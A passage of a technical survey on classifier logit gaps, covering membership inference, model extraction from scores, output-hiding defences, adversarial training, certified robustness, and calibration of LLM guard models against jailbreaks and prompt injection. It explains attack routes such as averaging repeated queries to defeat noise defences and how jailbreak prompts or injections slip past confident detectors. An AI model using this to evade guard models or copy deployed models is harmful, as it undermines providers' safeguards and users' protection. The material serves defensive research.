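| Less overfitting | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.72% | 3.48% | 80.13% |
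| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.52% | 0.83% | 59.25% |

This protection does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez emphasise the twentyfold fall in the separate-spread column, but an attacker would switch to the shared spread, which makes the fall about twelvefold. Even 0.83% is eight times what guessing would achieve. On CIFAR-100, the attack still found 2.4% of members after both changes.

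Earlier evaluations also chose the threshold using the target's own membership labels, which a real attacker doesn't have. With about 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows less than one false positive, so that method always gave a precision of 100%. Jebreel and Sánchez instead chose thresholds from the shadow models, which gave the lower figures in the table.

LiRA also flagged different images as training data from run to run. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, it flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. Its ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.835 between runs. LiRA is therefore better at showing a developer which parts of a dataset are at risk than at proving that one person's record is in it. It remains a common reference point. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership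 Inference Attacks* (2025) uses it as the representative attack and notes that RMIA, a newer attack, matches it when the attacker can train many shadow models.

### Copying a model from its scores

In model extraction, an attacker submits many inputs and trains a copy on the answers. A returned label tells the copy only that cat should come first. The scores also tell it that cat should lead dog by 3 and fox by 4. For a linear classifier with n inputs, each logit difference is an equation in n weights and a constant, so n + 1 suitable queries determine them all exactly. A neural network has no such shortcut, and the attacker trains the copy to minimise

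$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p and q are the service's and the copy's probabilities, usually both at a raised temperature. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal, which means that all the logit differences are equal too.

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-110 on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. They then let an attacker who had no true labels query it once with each of the other 25,000 images. The original model was 64.0% accurate. A copy with the same design reached 61.0%, and copies with two other designs reached 59.7% and 60.1%.

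Outside the laboratory, the email filter Proofpoint Email Protection included scores in message headers. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, someone who collected these scores could build a copycat model and use it to write emails that would receive more favourable scores. The entry doesn't report that criminals had done this.

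Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. It says that the exposed score was an intermediate one from a spam engine, that the product didn't use it directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer engine that the method didn't affect. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, which is low. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the same rating, along with 4.3, or medium, under an older scoring system. Proofpoint told customers that they could remove the scores from messages without weakening the filter. Customers who did so would no longer be able to use the scores to see how the filter had judged a message.

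### Rounding the scores or removing them

Rounding the scores is the mildest way to hide the gap. Rounded to two decimals, the cat photograph's scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the attacker knows only that the gap is between 2.93 and 3.04. This blocks the simplest finite-difference estimates. If the gap has a slope of 0.05 for a pixel value, changing that value by 8/255 moves the gap by 0.0016, which is too little to change even the third decimal of the scores.

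Square Attack makes much larger changes. Its first squares on a 32 by 32 image cover 147 values and can change each by up to 16/255, which could move the gap by as much as 0.46. A move of that size would raise dog's score from 0.05 to 0.07, which the attacker would see. Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. In a two-class model, every gap above 5.3 appears as 1.00 and 0.00, so the attacker learns nothing until a trial change brings the gap below that level. Rounding also makes membership inference harder, because log-odds of 6 and 8 both appear as 1.00. Honest users still get the same predictions after rounding, but they can no longer rank the most confident ones or set a threshold such as 0.999.

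If a classifier returned only the label, a company that sends uncertain predictions to a person would have no confidence score for choosing which ones to send. Label-only searches and transfer attacks would still work. Carlini and colleagues note that label-only membership inference can match the average accuracy of older attacks that use scores, but they leave open whether it works at low false-positive rates.

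Wang and colleagues found that removing the scores did little to prevent copying. A copy trained on the ResNet-110's labels alone reached 60.5%, about the same as copies trained on its full scores. The 25,000 labels evidently contained most of the information needed to train the copy. Scores might help more when an attacker has fewer queries.

### Misleading scores

A service can also return scores that mislead the attacker. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) proposes post-processing a model's output to hinder score-based query attacks. For a simple example, suppose a service reports every gap D between 2.5 and 3.5 as 6 − D, every gap between 1.5 and 2.5 as 4 − D, and so on, but leaves gaps below 0.5 alone. This never changes the winning class. If an attacker lowers the cat photograph's gap from 3 to 2.9, the reported gap rises from 3 to 3.1, so Square Attack discards the change even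 though it helped.

Honest users would see gaps that are wrong by up to 1. With two classes, a gap of 2.6 gives a confidence of 0.931, but the service would report 0.968. The defence still wouldn't stop a single change that lowers the gap from 3 to 2.4, because the service would report 1.6. An attacker who worked out the rule could reverse it, and it wouldn't affect attackers who use only labels or a substitute model. The title of *Dashed Line Defense* mentions adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

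### Noise scaled to the gap

Caliber, Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, adds random noise to the logits before softmax, but only for accounts that the provider suspects of copying. The same noise can ruin one model and barely affect another whose logits are larger. The provider therefore measures the median logit gap S on ordinary inputs and sets the noise variance σ² as a multiple of S². A fitted curve gives the multiple that preserves a chosen share of the model's accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the accuracy was within 1.1% of the target on average, in relative terms.

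If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to two logits that differ by D, they keep their order with probability $\Phi(D/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise therefore changes uncertain predictions more often than confident ones. With σ = 1, the cat logit stays above the dog logit 98% of the time at a gap of 3, but only 64% at a gap of 0.5.

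The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100 when the provider aims to keep 95%, 85% or 75% of the original accuracy.

| Model | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, as the flagged account sees it | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Copy, same design as the service | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

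At the strongest setting, the copies lose 9 to 11 points of accuracy while the service loses 17, and all three copies are more accurate than the answers they learned from, because training on thousands of images averages out part of the noise. An honest customer whom the provider flags by mistake can't average out the noise this way, and loses more accuracy than the thief does. Wrongly flagged customers who read only the labels may not notice mild noise, but those who use the scores get wrong values at every setting. Customers whom the provider doesn't flag lose nothing.

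An attacker can also submit each image several times and average the answers, which divides the noise variance by the number of repeats. At the 75% setting, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, compared with 60.5% without noise. The provider can prevent this by always giving the same image the same noise, which held the copy at 50.3% after 16 repeats. The attacker then has to submit slightly different versions of each image, since each version receives its own noise.

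Caliber can also return only labels, by adding the noise to the scores internally and then picking the label with the highest score. A copy trained on such labels reached 44.9%, and taking a majority vote over 64 repeats raised this to 56.0%. In this mode, every flagged customer gets less accurate results, because the service can't disturb the scores without also changing some labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the noise only against copying, but it would also disturb a search for adversarial examples. Square Attack compares the gaps of two images, and independent noise with σ = 1 on every logit gives that comparison a standard deviation of 2. Noise that large would hide the effect of a square that lowers the gap by 0.46. Averaging about 19 queries of each image would bring the noise down to the size of the change, so the search would still be possible but would take many more queries. An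 adversarial example made on a substitute model needs none of those queries.

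## Defences that enlarge the gap or bound how fast it can shrink

Hiding or disturbing the scores slows an attacker but does not move the decision boundary. To move the boundary away from an image, a defender has to make the logit gap large relative to how fast an allowed change to the image can reduce the gap.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, write this requirement as an inequality. Suppose that the logit of class k changes by at most $L_k$ per unit of L-infinity distance, wherever the image starts. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the top logit falls by at most $L_{\text{top}}\,\varepsilon$ and the logit of another class j rises by at most $L_j\,\varepsilon$. The prediction therefore can't change if, for every other class,

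$$z_{\text{top}} - z_j > (L_{\text{top}} + L_j)\,\varepsilon$$

For the cat photograph, with a gap of 3 and ε = 8/255, the rates for cat and dog have to add up to less than 95.6. In the earlier linear example, the gap could shrink by 153.6 per unit, so the attack succeeded.

A defender can widen the gap or lower the rates. Defences that only rescale the logits don't help, because they multiply both sides of the inequality by the same number. Some defences only encourage the network to satisfy the inequality, so the defender has to attack the network to find out how well they worked. Others limit the rates, which can let the defender prove that a particular prediction will hold.

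### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images. Write θ for the network's weights and J for the cross-entropy loss. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x_n + \delta_n, y_n; \theta)$$

For each batch of images, the training program first runs projected gradient descent against the current weights to approximate the inner maximum. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps, as in Kanai and colleagues' experiments, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

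The attack used in training may miss the worst change to an image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and guarantees nothing about the finished network.

Adversarial training narrows the logit gaps. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another adversarially. The ordinary network had 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under two Auto-PGD attacks, while the adversarially trained one had 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained network's highest logits were lower on average, and its gaps clustered near zero. Few gaps were above 5, so few of its predictions can have had a confidence above 0.993.

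A classifier with smaller gaps can still be more robust if its slopes shrink even more. For example, suppose the gap is 2 and the mean absolute slope is 0.01 over 3072 pixel values. By a linear estimate, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 reduces the gap by less than 1, so the prediction holds.

Seguin and colleagues found that images with larger gaps were much more likely to withstand attack in the adversarially trained network, but found no such relationship in the ordinary network. The two kinds of network were also confident about different images, and the adversarially trained ones tended to be more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. When the researchers ranked each class's images by confidence, 11.8% had very different ranks in the two kinds of network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks.

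Shrinking the logits directly doesn't reproduce the robustness that adversarial training gives. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks to match an adversarially trained network's logits on clean images, and the new networks gained some robustness. Slight changes to those logits, such as shuffling the values of the lower-ranked classes, could reduce or remove that gain. A simple penalty on large logits provides none of this image-specific information.

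### Maximising the distance to the boundary

Adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that this suits some images badly. If an image is closer to the boundary than ε, lowering the loss at distance ε doesn't necessarily move the boundary away from it. Their alternative, max-margin adversarial training, chooses a distance for each image:

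1. If the network misclassifies the image, train on the clean image as usual.
2. Otherwise, run projected gradient descent, then search along the direction it found for the point where the prediction changes.
3. If that point is closer than a chosen cap, adjust the weights to lower the loss there.

Ding and colleagues prove that a small enough adjustment of the last kind increases the distance to the boundary if step 2 has found the nearest boundary point. In practice, the search is approximate. They also keep some clean loss for correctly classified images, because without it the loss became so flat around the images that the search worked poorly.

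In one comparison, 37.8% of a sample of training images were within an L2 distance of 0.05 of the decision boundary after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under many runs of projected gradient descent, including attacks transferred from other models. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy.

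| Training | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Adversarial, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

Adversarial training with ε = 24/255 produced a network that did little better than guessing. Max-margin training still worked with an even larger cap on the distance, because it adjusts the distance to suit each image.

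These results didn't hold up under stronger attacks. When Kanai and colleagues trained their own max-margin models and tested them with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 2 to 8 points higher, so max-margin training had partly traded robustness for clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by running a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it found nothing that projected gradient descent had missed.

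### The one-versus-the-rest loss

To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues examined the true-class gaps of attacked training images. After ordinary adversarial training, the gaps formed two groups, one close to zero and one well above it. Max-margin training and several methods that give extra weight to images near the boundary produced a single group near zero. Those methods had put less emphasis on the easy images without widening the gaps of the hard ones.

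Their remedy is to use a different loss on the hard images:

$$J_{\text{OVR}} = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

This one-versus-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with zero as the dividing line. It is small only when the true logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below zero. For the cat photograph, the loss is 3.45 because the logits for dog and fox are positive, while the cross-entropy is 0.066. Subtracting 3.5 from every logit lowers the one-versus-the-rest loss to 0.48 but doesn't change the cross-entropy.

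Cross-entropy falls as long as the gap between the logits grows. To minimize the new loss, training must raise the true logit and lower the others, and each moves about as far as the whole gap would under cross-entropy. Kanai and colleagues prove that if training could move the logits directly, the gap would eventually be twice as large as under cross-entropy. In actual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it was 1.87 times as large.

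Doubling the logit gap gives no extra protection if the slopes, which determine how fast the gap can shrink, double too. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared the gaps with the gradient norms at each image, and estimated that their method left fewer images vulnerable to attack than adversarial training in most settings. This is not a guarantee, because the slopes may be steeper a short distance from the image. They applied the new loss only to the hardest images in each batch, which made up 40% of the batch for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Applying it to more images kept widening the gaps on the training set, but robust accuracy on test images fell because the network overfitted.

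The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | Max-margin | One-versus-the-rest | TRADES | One-versus-the-rest with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.0% (81.6%) | 37.2% (85.5%) | 49.4% (81.9%) | 48.8% (82.5%) | 49.8% (81.4%) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% (85.6%) | 43.1% (87.8%) | 53.1% (85.0%) | 52.9% (84.2%) | 53.3% (83.1%) |
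| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.6% (89.8%) | 41.0% (93.9%) | 48.5% (90.0%) | 49.4% (88.7%) | 49.9% (88.5%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 23.7% (53.0%) | 18.4% (60.6%) | 24.3% (52.1%) | 23.2% (53.8%) | 24.6% (51.6%) |

The new loss gained 0.6 to 2.9 points over adversarial training. More data made a bigger difference. With a million synthetic images and a slightly different WideResNet, plain adversarial training reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10, and the new loss raised this to 60.9%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists the same CIFAR-100 figures for the method as the original paper, down to the error margins, so it probably copied them rather than testing the method independently.

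### The Lipschitz certificate

Proving that a prediction will hold requires a limit on the slopes everywhere around the image. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if changing the image by an L2 distance of r never moves the list of logits by an L2 distance of more than Lr.

To change the prediction, the attacker has to bring the top logit and some other logit together. If the list of logits may move only a fixed distance, the most efficient way is to lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts and leave the rest alone. Each then moves by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference between them shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. The prediction can't change while this is less than the gap, which means for any change shorter than

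$$R = \frac{\text{logit gap}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a gap of 3 and L = 10, the certified radius R is 3/14.14 = 0.21. The smallest logit change that closes the gap moves each of the two logits by 1.5, a total distance of 2.12, which takes an input change of at least 0.212. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the gap to 300 and L to 1,000, so the radius is still 0.21. For L-infinity distances, with L defined in the same way, Brau and colleagues' general formula uses 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$.

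The radius is a guaranteed lower limit on the distance to the boundary, but a small enough L is hard to find. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid but usually very loose bound. If 20 layers can each double distances, the product is about a million, and the cat photograph's radius would be 0.000002. The true constant may be far smaller, since the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

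A limit can be much tighter if it only has to hold near one image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that, for a network that classifies handwritten digits, such local limits gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as a trivial bound did.

The other solution is to design the network so that L is known in advance. If no layer increases distances, the whole network has L = 1. The usual building blocks are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Computing the guarantee then takes a single pass through the network, because the gap is the only unknown. *LiST* points out that such a strict constraint often prevents the network from producing the large gaps it needs.

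A prediction from these networks can be certifiably robust even when its confidence is low. With L = 1, a gap of 0.20 is enough to certify a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, but in a two-class network it gives a confidence of only 0.55.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. They kept the matrices orthogonal throughout training, replaced convolutions with shifts that move some of the values at each position to neighbouring positions, and used the absolute value as the nonlinear step. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

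### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network without knowing anything about its slopes. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the class that wins the most votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. No change with an L2 length below

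$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. With σ = 0.5, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The two probabilities are how often the network predicts each class under noise, not softmax confidences. Each noisy copy counts as one vote, whether the network's confidence in its prediction is 0.51 or 0.999. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes no votes, so the radius stays the same.

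The formula resembles the Lipschitz certificate because averaging over noise limits how fast the votes can change. Moving the image changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for any class by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is 2 in the example. The difference of 2.56 between the two classes can therefore shrink by at most 4 per unit, so the image must move at least 2.56/4 = 0.64 to close it. The worst case is a flat boundary, where moving the image straight towards it shrinks the difference at exactly this rate.

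The defender can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *RRISE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which replaces $p_A$ with a cautious lower estimate and $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$. This limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% risk of error, 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 1.6, and 100,000 certify 1.9. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or almost two minutes per image.

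More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that no single noise level performs well at both small and large radii, and uses a second network to choose the level for each image.

The network used for voting also needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% with ordinary training and 60.4% with noisy training, at an L1 radius of 0.5 (L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes). The paper reports 76.1% for its own method at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. But the new method replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around each image, and any error in the approximation could invalidate the guarantee, so its results need independent confirmation.

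### Current robustness results

RobustBench is a public catalogue of defended models tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared its 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. In the table, the results under attack are for the catalogue's most robust models, and the certified results are from Hu and colleagues' tests of their own networks.

| Dataset | Evidence | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
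|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Certified | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Certified | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

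The newest models in RobustBench date from 2024, so better ones may exist outside it. The certified CIFAR-10 network was trained on extra synthetic images. The two ImageNet certificates come from separately trained networks. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues improved on the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison by 8.2 points at a radius of 1 but by only 0.5 points at 36/255, though they did so without the synthetic data that the earlier network used. The certified rows cover only Lipschitz networks, so they don't show how much randomised smoothing can certify.

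*LiST* explains that a model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 87.28% at an L2 distance of 0.5, while the certified network's proven accuracy is only 55.8% at 0.42. The certified network may be more robust than has been proven, and AutoAttack may overestimate the other model's robustness.

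### What robustness costs

The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the figures are 21.2% and 9.0%. Part of the difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. The same comparison gave 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100, though he could find exact matches for only some of those models.

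The certified ImageNet networks lose far more accuracy. Certifying a radius of 1 leaves Hu and colleagues' largest network misclassifying 59% of clean images.

### What a fixed limit leaves out

Robustness can fall quickly beyond the perturbation limit used in training. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the network trained with a limit of 8/255 had 46.47% accuracy under attack at that limit but 12.33% at twice the limit.

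Robustness in one norm also doesn't carry over fully to another. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest certified radius for CIFAR-10 in the table. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, changing every value by just one brightness level has an L2 length of 1.52, which is already outside a radius of 1. An L-infinity limit, in contrast, doesn't cover large changes to a few pixels, such as those made by a sticker. Rotating a photograph slightly can exceed both limits. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for robustness testing, reports that testing models in several norms exposed failures that testing in one norm had missed.

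Measured robustness also depends on the test images. Xie and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models on a million images from a collection of captioned pictures, and found that the models' robustness differed substantially from that measured on the standard test set.

Brau and colleagues emphasise that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network classifies a fox as a dog with high confidence, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within the radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it excludes such cases, but a user who sees a certificate for a new photograph can't tell from it whether the prediction is correct.

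Certifying a classifier's predicted class doesn't protect its confidence. Within the certified radius, an attacker may still be able to shrink the gap almost to zero. Preventing that requires a separate bound on the confidence, as in certified calibration.

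## Logit gaps when the classifier is a language model

A language model also works as a classifier. At each step it gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a safety check based on token logits, describes vocabularies as having tens of thousands of tokens.

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and all the top token's rivals are tied, the top token needs a logit lead of log 9 + log 99,999 ≈ 13.7 to reach a probability of 0.9. In practice, the rivals' logits differ widely, because most tokens make no sense at any given point in a sentence. If ten rivals tie and the rest are negligible, a lead of 4.5 is enough.

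The logit gap between two tokens can be narrow even when the model is confident in its answer, because both tokens can begin the same answer. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of France, the model may give similar logits to "Paris" and to "The", the start of "The capital is Paris".

### Sampling

An image classifier normally reports the class with the highest logit. A language model often picks its next token at random, in proportion to the softmax probabilities, so a token with a lower logit is sometimes picked. The table shows how often this happens when there are only two possible tokens.

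| Logit gap | Top token | Weaker token drawn, temperature 1 | Weaker token drawn, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 3 | A | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | A | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | A | 47.5% | 45.0% |

At a gap of 5 and a temperature of 1, sampling picks the weaker token about 7 times in 1,000. If an attacker narrows the gap to 1, sampling picks that token more than a quarter of the time. The top token stays the same, so someone who checked only that token would miss the change.

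Small probabilities also add up over a long reply. If the gap were 5 at each of 200 steps, 74% of replies would contain at least one weaker token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the reply.

Adversarial prompts can shift the balance between tokens that begin a refusal and tokens that begin a compliant answer. *GradShield* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, measures this balance as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the response. The measure is only a proxy, since a reply that begins with "I" may still comply. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful replies beginning with "I can help", the logit of "Sure" still rose significantly.

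### From verdict tokens to a safety score

Many companies use a second language model, called a guard model, to check what users write and what the chatbot answers. The guard model replies with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn that verdict into a score. They take the logits of the two verdict tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and apply the two-class form of softmax:

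$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Blocking every text with a score above t is the same as blocking it when

$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} > \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard model blocks a text when "unsafe" has the higher logit. At a threshold of 0.9, the logit for "unsafe" has to be higher by at least 2.20, and at 0.1 it can be lower by up to 2.20.

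In Liu and colleagues' tests with almost empty inputs, similar changes in the logit gap produced very different changes in probability. They gave each guard model a single space, then the single word "unsafe". Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, while WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%, so its verdict stayed the same. Converted to logits, these are drops of about 2.6 for Llama-Guard and 2.9 for WildGuard. WildGuard's probability changed less because it started with a larger gap.

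Another drawback of the two-token score is that it can be high even when both tokens are unlikely, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.03 and "safe" 0.01, the score is 0.75, although the model would output something else 96% of the time. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-token score but also keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a check.

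The model may also split a verdict's probability among several spellings. *Granite Guardian* (2024) takes the most probable tokens and adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes", then does the same for "no". Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.3. Comparing only the capitalised tokens gives a risk score of 0.625, while counting both spellings of "yes" gives 0.70.

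### Calibration on ordinary and jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for user prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for chatbot responses. On one test set, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, which was too high for their accuracy. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

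The researchers also tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety rules. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. If the F1 score is for the unsafe class, as is usual, WildGuard's accuracy was at least 86.6%, so overconfidence could contribute at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21.5 points or more must come from groups of verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. The jailbreak prompts may have narrowed the logit gap without reversing it, as underconfidence attacks do on image classifiers.

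Temperature scaling helped only a little. With a temperature fitted on one dataset, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but the average ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's bias on a blank input. With two verdicts, this means subtracting the blank input's logit difference from that of every later input. Llama-Guard2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 4.5 to the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. A prompt with a 0.02 probability of being unsafe would then get 0.65, changing the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". The method lowered this model's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised it on responses from 23.2% to 30.2%.

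### Newer guard models

Overconfidence persists in more recent guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, which uses verdict tokens, and 0.0875 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. The largest Qwen3Guard was slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Good ranking doesn't require good calibration, because doubling every logit difference leaves the ranking unchanged.

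Lek and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict one verdict token encourages it to rely on a few suspicious words. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, models trained this way often jumped from a low score to near certainty at a single fragment, such as "credit card details".

LLaDA-Guard reverses the question. It hides some of the tokens in the text, then estimates how probable the hidden tokens are if the text is labelled "unsafe" and if it is labelled "safe". The score is again a difference between two log-probabilities:

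$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

The probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1 text in 100 is unsafe, we have to subtract 4.6 from $s$, by Bayes' rule, so a score of 4.6 means a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99. An operator who receives few unsafe messages therefore needs to make this correction, even if the model was well calibrated on a balanced test set.

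Calibration can also fail without an attacker, when the kind of input changes. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that decides confident cases itself and refers the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers chose a threshold that let it decide at least 80% of the development examples. Without their calibration training, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three benchmarks covering unfamiliar uses, such as AI agents and custom policies.

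If an operator can't see the guard model's logits, a separate model can estimate whether each verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports that such models ranked verdicts well on unfamiliar datasets, but the best of them had an ECE of 0.206. A reviewer could use these models to choose which verdicts to check first, but shouldn't take their probabilities literally.

### Missed attacks with high confidence

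Average calibration can look good even when the guard is confidently wrong about nearly every attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examines detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a language model in a document or email. Its three main detectors have a separate output for each class instead of verdict tokens, but they also use softmax.

For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, and kept it for all the other tests. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a 0.99 to 1.00 probability of being harmless. The threshold may partly explain these high probabilities, because a detector with a threshold of 0.01 can only miss attacks to which it gives a probability above 0.99 of being harmless.

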